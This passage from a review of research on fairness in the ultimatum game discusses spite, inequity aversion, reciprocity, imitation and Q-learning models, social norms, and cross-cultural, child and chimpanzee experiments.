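Rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing, which may satisfy someone who values equality, but also someone who hates having less than the other player. Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, separated these motives by having the same people play both the ultimatum game and the dictator game. They surveyed a representative sample of 754 adults from one city in their homes, and repeated the study with 623 university students. The sum to be divided was €20, and responders said in advance which offers they would accept.

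In the city sample, 45 per cent of people refused every offer below half, compared with 19 per cent of the students. Among those who refused, about 70 per cent in both samples split the money equally as dictators, while 17 per cent of the city residents and 15 per cent of the students gave nothing. Brañas-Garza and colleagues call those who gave nothing spiteful, because they punished unfairness but were completely unfair themselves. They made up about 8 per cent of the city sample and 3 per cent of the student sample.

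The 70 per cent figure partly reflects how many people split equally as dictators. Those who gave nothing were about as likely to refuse unequal offers as those who gave half, and both groups refused more often than people who gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt's function can describe all of them, since it allows the value of a to be high when b is 0. A high value of a may therefore measure envy rather than concern for fairness.

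Brañas-Garza and colleagues consider it clear evidence of spite when someone refuses an offer and also gives nothing as a dictator. The same behaviour could come from a habit of hard bargaining learned from payoffs, which would lead someone to hold out for more when the other person might give way and to keep everything when nobody could refuse. But if all refusals came from this habit, most of the people who refused should have given nothing as dictators, and only about one in six did. This is some of the best evidence that own payoff alone doesn't explain refusals, although a habit of sharing could also come from rewards.

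A responder who refuses an offer for future gain needs to be patient, but *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining* found that impatience predicts spite-based behaviour. Other people may still refuse for future gain.

Spite might also help fair offers to evolve. *The evolution of fairness through spite* (Forber and Smead, 2014) models a population in which each player proposes once and responds once in every encounter. Proposers can offer either 0.1 or 0.5 of the total. Selfish and spiteful players both make low offers, but only the selfish ones accept them. Two other types always offer half, and one of these accepts low offers while the other refuses them.

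When players met at random, 71 per cent of simulated populations ended up entirely selfish, and the rest entirely made fair offers. Forber and Smead then assumed that, with probability r, a player meets someone of a different type instead of a random member of the population. Suppose that nearly everyone is selfish and a few players are spiteful. A spiteful player meets selfish ones and earns 0.9. A selfish player earns 1 against another selfish player but only 0.1 against a spiteful one, which averages 1 − 0.9r. Spite spreads when

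0.9 > 1 − 0.9r

so r must exceed one ninth. At r = 0.15, no population stayed entirely selfish, and 61 per cent of offers were fair on average. Most populations became a mixture of spiteful players and players who offer half but accept anything. Spiteful players can't gain a relative advantage by refusing an equal split, because that would cost them as much as it cost the proposer. More spite didn't mean more fairness, however, since fair offers fell to 44 per cent when r was 0.30.

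The condition for spite to spread is demanding. Forber and Smead note that small populations produce this kind of mixing naturally, because players never meet themselves, but the effect is only 1/(N − 1) in a population of N. It exceeds one ninth only when there are fewer than ten players. The calculation also assumes that selfish players meet spiteful ones in a fraction r of their encounters even when spiteful players are very rare, which is hard to arrange.

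Spite succeeds here because the model rewards players for doing better than others. A Q-learner, which gains nothing from another player's loss, could not learn spite in this way. Forber and Smead also distinguish spite from punishment. In a population where nearly everyone offers half, a player who refuses a low offer is responding to a broken expectation. In the mixed population, low offers are common, so refusing one doesn't enforce any shared standard.

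### Does a fairness preference make maximisation true by definition?

If utility can include equality, bad intentions or another person's loss, a critic may object that some utility function will fit any behaviour. For this reason, economists have traditionally avoided explaining puzzling results by changing their assumptions about people's preferences. Fehr and Schmidt (2000) raise this worry in *Theories of Fairness and Reciprocity* and answer that experiments can now tell different preferences apart.

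Their own theory supports this answer, because experiments have contradicted it, which could not happen if the theory were true by definition. With fixed values of a and b, the function predicts equal refusal rates in Falk and colleagues' four games and no refusals in the impunity game, and both predictions failed. Even the general claim that people maximise some utility function could be false, because it requires their choices to be consistent with one another. Andreoni and Miller varied how much it cost dictators to give, and found in 2002 that nearly all of them chose consistently.

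The objection is stronger when theorists adjust the function after seeing each result. Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked criticised how Fehr and Schmidt had chosen the values of a and b, and Fehr and Schmidt replied in *On Inequity Aversion*. One difficulty is that, in the model, proposers offer half whether their b is 0.55 or 0.6, so ultimatum offers can't show which value is right. Yet Fehr and Schmidt also applied their theory to a game in which four people contribute to a common pot and can pay to punish each other. In their example, a person who could keep everyone contributing needs a b of at least 0.6, exactly the value they had assumed for the fairest 40 per cent.

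None of this supports the claim that reward alone explains fairness. Someone with a positive a maximises utility but may give up money to do so, and therefore doesn't maximise material reward.

### Strong reciprocity and its critics

Fehr and Schmidt's 2006 survey distinguishes weak reciprocity, in which people return favours and retaliate because they expect to benefit later, from strong reciprocity, in which they do so when they can expect no later benefit. The Q-learners' refusals are a form of weak reciprocity, while supporters of strong reciprocity regard refusals in single anonymous encounters as evidence for their theory.

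Fehr and Schmidt also point to people who reward kindness. In one type of experiment, an employer offers a wage and the worker then chooses how much costly effort to make. A selfish worker makes the least effort possible, whatever the wage. They report that often about 40 per cent of workers, and sometimes more than half, worked harder for higher wages, although many others behaved selfishly.

If the same motive led people to punish unfairness and to reward kindness, those who did one should also tend to do the other. A later paper by Yamagishi's group, *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* (2012), found that refusing unfair offers did not correlate with generosity in the dictator game, returning trust in the trust game or cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Participants' answers to questions afterwards suggested that they refused unfair offers because accepting would have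 meant accepting an inferior status. *Is costly punishment altruistic?* (Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues, 2016) similarly found that extraordinarily altruistic adults punished unfair offers no more often than other people.

The lack of correlation may arise because two different groups of people refuse. Brañas-Garza and colleagues found that refusals were most common among the most and the least generous dictators, and a U-shaped relationship like this can produce a correlation close to zero. Some people who refuse may therefore be strong reciprocators, but a refusal alone doesn't show which ones.

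In 2012, the philosopher Francesco Guala accepted that laboratory experiments show many people are willing to give up money to punish others, but he doubted that such punishment sustains cooperation outside the laboratory. He argued that in the small societies anthropologists have studied, people acting alone seldom take on a heavy burden to punish someone. They usually rely on gossip, ridicule or exclusion, or act together so that the burden on each person is small.

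Herbert Gintis and Fehr replied that acting together still requires people willing to take part. They also argued that costly punishment may be rare because so many people are prepared to use it that few provoke it. Fehr and Schmidt illustrate how this could work with an experiment in which people could join a group that allowed punishment or one that didn't. Eventually everyone preferred the group that allowed it, and its members then cooperated fully without anyone having to punish. Rare punishment is therefore compatible with strong reciprocity. But punishment would also be rare if few people cared to punish, so field studies have to look at what happens when someone breaks a rule.

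Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd studied the Turkana, herders in Kenya who raid neighbouring groups for cattle. In 2011 they reported that Turkana communities punish men who desert or hold back in a fight. This shows that punishment can sustain cooperation without a state. But the community decides on the punishment together, as in the cases Guala describes, while a responder in the ultimatum game acts alone.

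Guala's doubts apply less to refusing a bad offer than to other forms of costly punishment. Someone who turns down a low wage or a poor price doesn't have to confront anyone or organise a group. Such refusals are common outside the laboratory, but selfish people can also refuse bad offers, either to protect their reputation or because they can choose another partner.

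## Imitation, chance and population structure

In Forber and Smead's model, spite spreads because strategies that earn more than others become more common. Many models of fairness work the same way, and modellers often interpret the process as people copying whoever earns more. Such imitation requires neither foresight nor a liking for fairness. In its simplest form it leads to low offers, so modellers have added neighbours, chance or limits on what players may do. *Models of the evolution of fairness in the ultimatum game* (Debove, Baumard and André, 2016) reviews 36 models and sorts them into six families. It reports no consensus among researchers, and possibly not even a debate.

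### Play, compare and copy

Each player has a fixed offer, p, and a fixed threshold, q. A round of imitation usually goes like this:

1. Two players each play the game with several others, in both roles, and add up what they earn.
2. They compare their totals.
3. One adopts the other's offer and threshold, with a probability that depends on the difference.

A common formula for the probability that one player copies another is 1/(1 + e^(−d/K)), where d is how much more the other player earned and K is the amount of noise. With K at 0.1, a player has an 88 per cent chance of copying someone who earned 0.2 more and a 12 per cent chance of copying someone who earned 0.2 less.

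In a large, well-mixed population, where anyone may meet anyone, low offers win for the same reason as in Nowak and colleagues' model without reputation. Chance can make lower acceptance thresholds common while offers are still well above them, and players who offer less then earn more. With many possible offers, this can happen repeatedly until offers are close to zero. Thresholds don't recover, because a player who demands more than the usual offer only loses deals. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* likewise concludes that selection alone leads responders to accept any positive amount.

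This decline takes time and a supply of new strategies. Chen, Belmonte and Griffin (2020), in *Imitation of Success Leads to Cost of Living Mediated Fairness*, simulated 150 players who started with random offers and thresholds, saved their earnings and paid a cost of living each round. Players moved towards the average strategy of richer players, giving the richest the most weight. When the cost of living was a tenth of the sum, offers settled between 0.42 and 0.54 in most runs, and thresholds between 0.15 and 0.31. When it was four-tenths, offers settled between 0.28 and 0.41.

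Offers of about half do best against random thresholds, so the players who make them earn the most early on and the others copy them. By the end, a lower offer would often earn more, but the players are all alike and nobody tries one. The generous offers are therefore left over from the random start, and the same may be true of the Q-learners' offers.

### Neighbours on a grid

Page, Nowak and Sigmund (2000) found that offers became much fairer when players on a grid dealt only with their neighbours. Iranzo, Román and Sánchez (2011) ran many more simulations and found the same effect under various copying rules, although the details differ.

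A calculation at the border between two groups shows why. Suppose fair players, who offer and demand 0.4, fill one side of the grid, and low players, who offer and demand 0.1, fill the other. Each player has four neighbours and plays both roles with each of them. Two players of the same kind earn 1 each. Across the border, the low player accepts 0.4 but the fair player refuses 0.1, so the fair player earns 0.6 and the low player 0.4. Each also has three neighbours of its own kind, so the fair player earns 3.6 in total and the low player 3.4. The low player is therefore more likely to copy the fair one than the other way round, and the fair side expands.

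In a well-mixed population, these fair players would have to start as more than 40 per cent of the population to win, because when they are rare they mostly meet low players. On a grid they can win from a smaller starting share, but a single fair player cannot, because it earns 2.4 when surrounded by low players, while each of its neighbours earns 3.4.

A Q-learner can get better offers by refusing, but the fair player doesn't. If it had accepted the 0.1, it would have earned 3.7 in total instead of 3.6, but its low neighbour would have earned 4.3 and the low side would have expanded. Refusing helps the fair player only because it lowers the neighbour's total by more than its own and imitation depends on who earns more, which is close to the way spite spreads.

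The advantage should largely disappear if responders copy only other responders, because refusing an offer then doesn't hurt their competitors. *Emergent Dynamics of Fairness in the Spatial Coevolution of Proposer and Responder* describes such a model, with separate populations of proposers and responders on a grid. When payoffs strongly affected which strategies spread, offers and thresholds occasionally rose quickly but tended to fall back to about 0.05.

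The outcome also depends on how finely players can divide the sum. *Accuracy in strategy imitations promotes the evolution of fairness* (Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó, 2012) splits the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and lets players choose one interval for their offer and one for their threshold. With three or five intervals, only the two least generous workable strategies survived. With more intervals, a single strategy eventually took over. The table gives the midpoints of the intervals that won most often.

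| Number of intervals | Winning offer | Winning threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 21 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 41 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 81 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 161 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The border calculation suggests a reason. A player who offers and demands x, and refuses a neighbour's lower offers, earns 1 − 2x more than that neighbour. A player who offers x but accepts offers one interval lower earns 2/N less than a neighbour who makes the lower offer, where N is the number of intervals. With many intervals, this loss is small, so fairer strategies can keep winning until x is close to one half. In the simulations, the winning offer was always two to four intervals below one half.

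In Szolnoki and colleagues' model, a menu of three choices led to low offers, and fair offers required a long menu. This is the opposite of the concern about the Q-learning simulation, where having only three possible offers may have produced the equal split. Szolnoki and colleagues got much the same results when they replaced a tenth of the grid's links with random ones, so fairness doesn't require a perfectly regular neighbourhood.

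### Players who offer what they would accept

Some modellers assume that players offer exactly their own acceptance threshold. They call such players "empathetic", although the players have no concern for anyone else. The assumption rules out players who offer 0.4 but would accept 0.1, whom players who make low offers exploit. Fair players then win even in a well-mixed population.

Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2012), in *Defense mechanisms of empathetic players in the spatial ultimatum game*, tested how much depends on this assumption. They placed five empathetic strategies on a grid, from very low to very generous, and added a sixth whose fixed offer and threshold could differ. If the added strategy demanded more than it offered, or offered more than 0.82, it died out and the fair strategy won. If it demanded less than it offered, and offered less than 0.82, the fair strategy never took over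 the whole grid and survived only for a narrow range of added strategies. Depending on the added strategy, low players took over, several strategies kept displacing one another, or players who offered more than half survived. The added strategy harmed the fair one mostly indirectly, by helping other strategies survive.

Fairness in these models therefore depends heavily on a rule that the modellers imposed. The rule has some support, because Sánchez and his colleagues found that players whose offers nearly matched their thresholds often emerged on grids even without the rule. But in a well-mixed population, nothing similar keeps thresholds close to offers.

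### Small populations and weak selection

In a small population, a strategy that earns less can still spread by luck. Rand, Tarnita and colleagues argued in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (2013) that this effect is enough to explain fairness between strangers, without neighbours or reputation.

They simulated 100 players who each played everyone else in both roles. After each round, one randomly chosen player replaced its strategy. With probability u, it mutated, taking a random new offer and threshold. Otherwise it copied a player chosen with probability proportional to e^(wπ), where π is that player's average payoff and w is the intensity of selection. If one player averages 1 and another 0.5, the first is about 150 times as likely to be copied when w is 10, but only 5 per cent more likely when w is 0.1.

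Under strong selection, offers and thresholds fell close to zero. Both rose as selection weakened, and offers stayed above thresholds across a wide range of settings. For very weak selection, Rand and colleagues also worked out which strategy would be most common in a population of N players:

- If Nu is at most 1, the most common offer and threshold are both one third.
- If Nu is above 1, the most common offer is (1 + Nu)/(4 + 2Nu) and the most common threshold is 1/(2 + Nu).

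With 100 players and a mutation rate of 3 per cent, the offer is 0.4 and the threshold 0.2. As mutations become more frequent, the offer approaches one half and the threshold approaches zero. Every player then faces nearly random opponents, so offering half earns the most and refusing an offer only loses money.

The figure of one third comes from contests between two strategies. When mutations are rare, a new strategy either dies out or takes over before the next one appears, so it matters only how much each earns relative to the other. Suppose one player offers and demands x and a rival offers and demands y, where y is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If y is below x, the first player refuses the rival's offer and earns 1 − 2x more than the rival. If y is above x, the rival refuses and the first player earns 2y − 1 more, which is negative when y is below one half. Averaged over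 all rivals, the first player's advantage is

x(1 − 2x) + (x − x²) = 2x − 3x²

which is greatest when x is one third. A higher x beats more rivals but by a smaller margin. As on the grid, refusing pays because it hurts a competitor. Rand and colleagues report the same results for separate populations of proposers and responders, which this reasoning does not explain.

In laboratory experiments, average offers mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.5 of the sum, and average thresholds between 0.2 and 0.35. Several combinations of selection and mutation in the model gave averages in both ranges. Individual offers varied more in the model than in experiments, and some simulated players offered more than half, which people rarely do.

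Rand and colleagues also had 140 people play a single anonymous game online for $0.40. Participants who found it less clear which people in their daily lives were successful made higher offers and demands, as the model predicts for people who developed their strategies under weaker selection. Those who considered first impressions less accurate made higher offers but not higher demands. Rand and colleagues treated this answer as a sign that the people around a participant behaved less consistently, which corresponds to frequent mutation in the model. The results fit the predictions, but the survey questions measure selection and mutation very indirectly, and people who give different answers may also differ in other ways that affect how they bargain.

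### Average behaviour can mislead

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, reran the model and concluded that its mutations account for much of the height of its offers and thresholds. A mutant's threshold can be anything from 0 to 1, so if most players have a threshold of 0.1, nine mutants in ten have a higher one. When Akdeniz and van Veelen limited mutations to changes of at most 0.1 in either direction, average offers and thresholds were lower, and selection had to be much weaker to bring them up to human levels.

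When selection is so weak that payoffs have no effect, offers and thresholds average one half because that is the middle of the range, and both approach zero as selection becomes very strong. A modeller can therefore get almost any average in between by adjusting the selection strength, w, so matching the human average is weak evidence for a model. It also gives little support to an explanation based on reward, because the averages rise as reward loses influence.

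The averages also don't show how the simulated populations behave. With weak selection and rare mutations, nearly everyone in a population has the same strategy at any moment, but that strategy changes greatly over time. In human populations, individuals differ greatly from one another, much more than groups do. In the simulations, the average offer was below the average threshold almost as often as above it, so in many periods most deals would fail.

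Akdeniz and van Veelen then looked at the whole distribution of thresholds. If refusing never brings a benefit and only errors keep it going, low thresholds should be more common than high ones. They pooled eight experiments in which people stated their thresholds in advance, and found fewer thresholds below a quarter of the sum than between a quarter and a half. They therefore reject Rand and colleagues' model, Gale and colleagues' noisy learning model, and any other model in which refusing has no benefit. However, Rand and colleagues describe their own model as producing a broad distribution with a single peak and a most common threshold above zero. The objection is therefore more convincing against the revised versions than against the original.

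A related explanation is that people want only money but sometimes choose badly. If they make mistakes less often when they would lose more money, they should accept any positive offer more than half the time, however small. In data pooled from eleven experiments, people refused very low offers more often than they accepted them, which random mistakes by selfish players can't explain.

None of this rules out selfish explanations in which refusing brings a later benefit. The published version, *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (2023), makes this exception for commitment, where proposers learn that a responder will not accept less. The objection also doesn't apply to Q-learners with a fixed partner, because refusals can raise later offers. In *Evolution of Fairness in the Not Quite Ultimatum Game* (2014), the benefit can come even sooner, because the same two players may try again after a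 refusal, with a new offer and threshold drawn at random around their usual ones. Fair play evolves in this model without reputation or a grid.

Higher mutation rates don't help the argument based on errors either. In a 2026 paper also called *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, a model with population structure and a minimum time between births matched human behaviour less well when the mutation rate rose to 10 per cent.

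### How often people copy

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* attributes about 62 per cent of people's strategy choices to imitation, citing an experiment that Arne Traulsen and colleagues published in 2010. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma on a grid, so we can learn little directly about bargaining from the figure. The review also describes the other 38 per cent as strategy "changes" rather than choices, but a player who keeps the same strategy makes a choice without changing anything. In a game with only two actions, a player can also match a neighbour without copying anyone.

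The review cites later experiments in which people responded to what others did rather than to what others earned. These results are a problem for all the imitation models above, in which payoffs determine whom players copy.

In many ultimatum experiments, players could not imitate others in this way. In the four-country experiment and in Slonim and Roth's Slovak sessions, players learned only their own results, so they couldn't tell who was earning more. Proposers still changed their offers with experience. Imitation may have shaped the habits these players brought with them, but it cannot explain what they learned during the sessions.

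### Is imitation any less endogenous?

*Q-learning promotes the evolution of fairness and generosity in the ultimatum game* (Wu, Shen, Wang and Wan, 2025) compares the two kinds of learning most directly. In this study, mentioned earlier, players on a grid adjust their offers and thresholds instead of choosing from a fixed list. According to *A brief review*, the Q-learners became fairer than players who imitated others, but the review doesn't report by how much. The difference can be attributed to the learning rule only if both kinds of player had the same choices and neighbours. Even then, it would show that Q-learning produces more fairness than imitation on a grid, not that it needs fewer assumptions.

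The same review says that fairness emerges under reinforcement learning "without relying on external assumptions", and contrasts this with earlier models based on imitation. But a player who copies better-paid players is also following reward. Gale and colleagues pointed out that the same replicator equation can describe both imitation and reinforcement, so in that case the label doesn't affect the outcome.

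Modellers choose the noise, mutation rate, population size and network of neighbours in an imitation model, just as they choose a Q-learner's discount factor, memory and partner. Zheng and colleagues count population structure as exogenous, but having two players meet only each other for a hundred million rounds also imposes a very specific population structure.

An imitator, however, must know what others do and earn, while a Q-learner needs to know only its own payoffs and whatever its state contains. Q-learners also consider future reward, which the imitation rules here do not. These differences favour Q-learning as an account of someone who bargains in private with a regular partner.

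The most important difference between the two rules is that success under imitation depends on earning more than others, while a Q-learner gains nothing from a neighbour's loss. On a grid, an imitator's strategy can spread because refusing makes a neighbour poorer, even if the refusal never brings a better offer. In this respect, Q-learning is closer to reward maximisation as defined here. The grid models of fair play show that competition over relative payoffs can produce fair offers, but this does not establish that each player's pursuit of its own payoff does so.

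*A brief review* treats the two as complementary and notes that people switch between ways of deciding. In the cooperation models it cites, combining imitation with learning from experience often produced more cooperation than either rule alone.

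## Social norms

In some of the experiments on imitation, people responded to what others did and paid little attention to what others earned. Accounts based on social norms start from this kind of behaviour. According to these accounts, people offer equal shares and refuse unequal ones because they believe others do the same and think it right.

### What makes a rule a norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society*, defines a norm by the beliefs and preferences of the people who follow it. According to the book's opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it applies to a certain kind of situation and prefer to follow it, provided that they hold two beliefs:

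- Enough other people follow the rule (an empirical expectation).
- Enough other people expect them to follow it, and may reward or punish them accordingly (a normative expectation).

People follow the norm only when they hold both beliefs, so a norm can exist without anyone acting on it. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers. They repaired leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and put them in debt. This would make little sense unless they recognised a norm of returning favours.

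The condition on beliefs distinguishes a norm from a habit. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter, and everyone expects them to, but they would do so whatever others did or thought. The condition also distinguishes a norm from a fairness preference. Someone who simply dislikes unequal outcomes would still share equally after learning that nobody else does, while someone following a norm would probably stop.

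Bicchieri also distinguishes social norms from conventions, such as driving on the right. A driver who expects others to keep right has a selfish reason to do the same, whereas following a social norm often means giving something up.

People may follow a norm because they fear punishment, want to please others or accept that others are entitled to expect it of them. The first two reasons have little influence in anonymous encounters, so Bicchieri argues that a norm survives there only if enough people accept the expectation as legitimate. She believes people usually follow norms automatically once something in the situation brings the norm to mind, so they needn't think about these reasons at the time.

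### How one rule produces the offer and the refusal

Bicchieri (2005), in *A taste for fairness*, applies this idea to the ultimatum game. Let N be the share that the norm gives the responder, and let k measure how much a player minds a departure from it. Accepting an offer x below N is worth

x − k(N − x)

to the responder, and refusing is worth 0. The responder therefore accepts when

x ≥ kN/(1 + k)

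If N is one half and k is 2, the threshold is one third. An offer x below N is worth 1 − x − k(N − x) to the proposer, where k is now the proposer's own. Each extra unit offered reduces the proposer's share by 1 and the penalty for falling short of N by k. A proposer whose k is above 1 therefore offers N, and one whose k is below 1 offers only as much as the responder seems likely to accept. The same rule gives some proposers a reason to be fair, responders a reason to refuse low offers, and the remaining proposers a reason to fear refusal.

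When N is one half, these formulas match Fehr and Schmidt's inequality function if k is twice their a for the responder and twice their b for the proposer. The ordinary ultimatum game therefore can't distinguish the two theories. Their predictions differ when circumstances change what counts as fair. If N falls to 0.3, the responder above will accept 0.2, while the threshold in Fehr and Schmidt's theory stays at one third.

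Bicchieri sets the value of refusing at zero, even though a responder who refuses gets nothing, which is even further from N than the low offer was. She therefore assumes that a refusal cancels the violation. People may feel that it does, but the formula doesn't explain why.

In a 1996 experiment by John Kagel and colleagues, which Bicchieri discusses, players divided chips that were worth different amounts to the proposer and the responder. When the chips were worth three times as much to the proposer, and only proposers knew this, they offered about half the chips and responders seldom refused. Equal earnings would have required an offer of three-quarters. When the chips were worth less to the proposer, and again only proposers knew, the average offer fell to about 31 per cent of the chips and refusals rose to 21 per cent. Proposers therefore tended to choose whichever kind of equality,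 in chips or in earnings, favoured them. A preference for equal earnings doesn't explain this. A norm of equal division explains it better, but so does the assumption that proposers are selfish and want only to avoid a refusal.

### Changing the norm and leaving the payoffs alone

A player who cares only about money should make the same choices whatever the experimenter calls the game. In 1994, Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues renamed the proposer "seller" and the responder "buyer". Sellers offered less than proposers had, and buyers readily accepted less. Bicchieri attributes this to a belief that a seller may fairly earn more than a buyer. Proposers also offer less when they have earned the role by doing well in a quiz, although Bicchieri notes that responders don't always agree that this entitles proposers to more.

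Wording can also affect refusals. Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues reported in 2017 that responders were less willing to turn down low offers when the experimenters described this as reducing the proposer's payoff rather than rejecting the offer. People also judged "reducing" to be morally worse, although the act and its consequences were the same. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, review a growing number of such results. They argue that economists need models in which people care about how an action is described, especially when the description raises moral concerns.

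In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), Krupka and Weber measured norms separately, to answer the objection that one can explain any framing effect afterwards by claiming that the norm has changed. They asked people to rate how socially appropriate each possible choice in a dictator game was. They paid them for giving the most common rating, so raters had a reason to report what they thought others believed, whatever their own opinion.

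Krupka and Weber compared two versions of the game. In one, the dictator started with $10 and could give some away. In the other, both players started with $5, and the dictator could give or take up to $5. The possible final divisions were the same, but raters thought it worse to end up with all $10 by taking the other person's money than by giving nothing. Dictators also chose equal divisions more often in the version with taking. A model that combined money with the ratings predicted changes in behaviour across this and several earlier experiments, and the weights people placed on money and on the ratings were fairly constant. *Identifying social norms using coordination games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2015) found that dictators, recipients and uninvolved people gave similar ratings, so the ratings don't seem to reflect the rater's own interests.

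In 2007, John List showed that giving in the dictator game depends on the available options. Both players started with $5, and the dictator had another $5 to share. When dictators could only give or keep the money, 71 per cent gave something. That fell to 35 per cent when they could also take $1 from the other player, and to 10 per cent when they could take up to $5. A person who cares only about final amounts, and who prefers giving $1 to keeping everything, has no obvious reason to stop giving when taking becomes possible. But if people judge generosity against the worst thing they could have done, keeping the extra $5 looks quite decent once taking is an option.

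In *Do the right thing*, Bicchieri and Xiao (2007) changed dictators' expectations directly. When dictators' beliefs about what others did conflicted with their beliefs about what others thought right, their choices followed the former, and the latter had no significant effect. This fits Bicchieri's claim that normative expectations alone aren't enough to make people follow a norm, but simple conformity would produce the same result. In *Facing expectations*, by contrast, dictators could adjust their gift to what their partner expected, and many were willing to meet that expectation if it was reasonable.

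Other dictators' choices do not affect a dictator's earnings, so a person maximising reward at that moment should ignore them. These results are strong evidence against the idea that reward maximisation explains the choice itself. They are weaker evidence about its origin, because people may have learned through past rewards to follow different rules in shops, in families and among strangers. Most of the experiments also study giving, so they provide less evidence about why responders reject offers.

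### Fairness in fifteen societies

If norms guide bargaining, people from societies with different norms should bargain differently. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues tested this in *Economic Man in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (2001), using ultimatum and other games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average ultimatum offers ranged from 26 per cent of the stake among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Offers were higher where people traded more in markets and where cooperation mattered more to their livelihood. Individuals' wealth, age or sex did not explain how they played, but their play often resembled everyday dealings in their society. The researchers published a fuller account as *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (2005).

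Responders differed even more. In some societies they almost never refused, even when offers were very low. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, they often refused offers of more than half. Henrich and colleagues linked this to local gift-giving customs, in which accepting a large gift creates a debt and lowers the receiver's position. Neither a desire for money nor Fehr and Schmidt's function explains these refusals. Under that function, an offer of 70 per cent is worth 0.7 − 0.4b to the responder, which is positive for every b that Fehr and Schmidt allow.

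A second set of experiments kept five of the original populations and replaced the other ten. Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, gave players about a day's local wage to divide. They measured involvement in markets by the percentage of a household's calories that it bought instead of growing, hunting or gathering. Average ultimatum offers ranged from 25 to 51 per cent across the populations, and three patterns stood out:

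- Markets: an increase of 20 percentage points in bought calories went with an offer about 2 points higher.
- Religion: Christians and Muslims offered about 10 points more than people who practised a local religion or none.
- Community size: as communities grew from 50 people to 5,000, the most common acceptance threshold predicted by the statistical model rose from zero to half the sum.

The link between markets and offers did not depend on fear of refusal. It remained when the researchers controlled for the lowest offer people in each population would accept on average, and it also appeared in the dictator game, where recipients cannot refuse. If anything, people in more market-based communities refused offers less often than people in other communities of the same size.

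People in the smallest communities refused least, even though they should have the most dealings with the same few people. This counts against the view that anonymous refusals are a habit learned from such dealings. Henrich and colleagues explain that gossip and reputation can keep order in a small community, while larger ones need people to punish strangers. On their account, norms of this kind spread because societies that had them prospered, conquered others or attracted imitators. That kind of success is different from each person learning which behaviour brings them the most reward.

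A defender of the habit explanation could reply that people in very small communities seldom bargain, because kinship and custom already settle who gets what. The experiments can't rule this out, since they record what people do now and not how they came to do it.

Markets, religion and the other measures together accounted for only 14 per cent of the variation in individual ultimatum offers. The religion result disappeared when the researchers allowed for differences between continents, and they call it tentative because few participants had no world religion. The Au made fairly high offers although they bought only about 1 per cent of their calories. Henrich and colleagues also point out that a game played for cash with an anonymous stranger resembles a market transaction. People used to markets may recognise the situation more easily without being fairer in general.

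Differences within a single society also make it harder to attribute everything to culture. In 2011, Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace reported that 16 villages of the Pahari Korwa, a people in India, varied widely in how much they cooperated in a game about contributing to a common pot. They explained the variation by the villages' population and surroundings.

### Children and chimpanzees

If people must learn norms, fairness should develop with age and differ between societies. In a 2015 study, Peter Blake, Katherine McAuliffe and colleagues tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in seven countries. An experimenter divided sweets between two children, and one of them could accept the division or refuse it and leave both with nothing. In every country, children came to refuse divisions that gave them less than the other child. Older children in Canada, Uganda and the United States also refused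 divisions that gave them more, but those in the other four countries did not.

Local norms probably explain the second kind of refusal better than the first. The dislike of getting less may be innate, or it may come from experience that children share everywhere, such as competing with siblings. The experimenter chose the divisions, so neither kind of refusal could teach the other child to make better offers.

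Children also know the rule before they follow it. Craig Smith, Blake and Paul Harris asked children aged 3 to 8 how they should share stickers. Even the youngest said they should share equally, but they kept most of the stickers when given the chance. Only the older children did what they had said. Knowing a norm is therefore not enough to make someone follow it, which fits Bicchieri's distinction between the two.

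In 2007, Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello tested chimpanzees on a version of Falk and colleagues' four games. One chimpanzee chose one of two trays of raisins and pulled it halfway, and the other could pull it the rest of the way or leave it. Responders accepted nearly every offer that contained any raisins. They accepted 2 out of 10 whether the alternative had been an equal split or something worse, as a selfish player would in a single encounter.

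The dispute that followed was partly about method, because a chimpanzee had to do nothing for a minute to refuse an offer. In 2010, Phillip Smith and Alan Silberberg repeated the procedure with people and money. People refused unfair offers when refusing took one minute, but mostly accepted them when it took five. The original result may therefore reflect impatience as well as indifference to fairness.

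In 2013, Darby Proctor and colleagues let chimpanzees choose between two tokens, one for an equal division of rewards and one for an unequal division. The chimpanzees making these offers chose the equal token more often when they needed their partner's cooperation, and young children behaved similarly. Jensen and colleagues objected that the partners never refused an offer. Without refusals, the proposers had no selfish reason to become fairer, and it was unclear whether they understood the game.

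Chimpanzees live with the same companions for years and learn well from rewards, so the findings suggest that long-term companionship and reward learning alone don't produce refusals of unfair offers. But the findings don't contradict the Q-learning results, in which short-sighted learners also accepted low offers.

### How selfish players could settle on a convention

Payoffs may still explain where norms come from. In 1993, the economist Peyton Young published a model in which two groups, such as landlords and tenants, bargain over many generations. Each player demands a share of a fixed total. If the two demands add up to no more than the total, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, they get nothing. Players know a sample of the other group's recent demands and usually make whichever demand would have earned the most against it, but occasionally they make a mistake.

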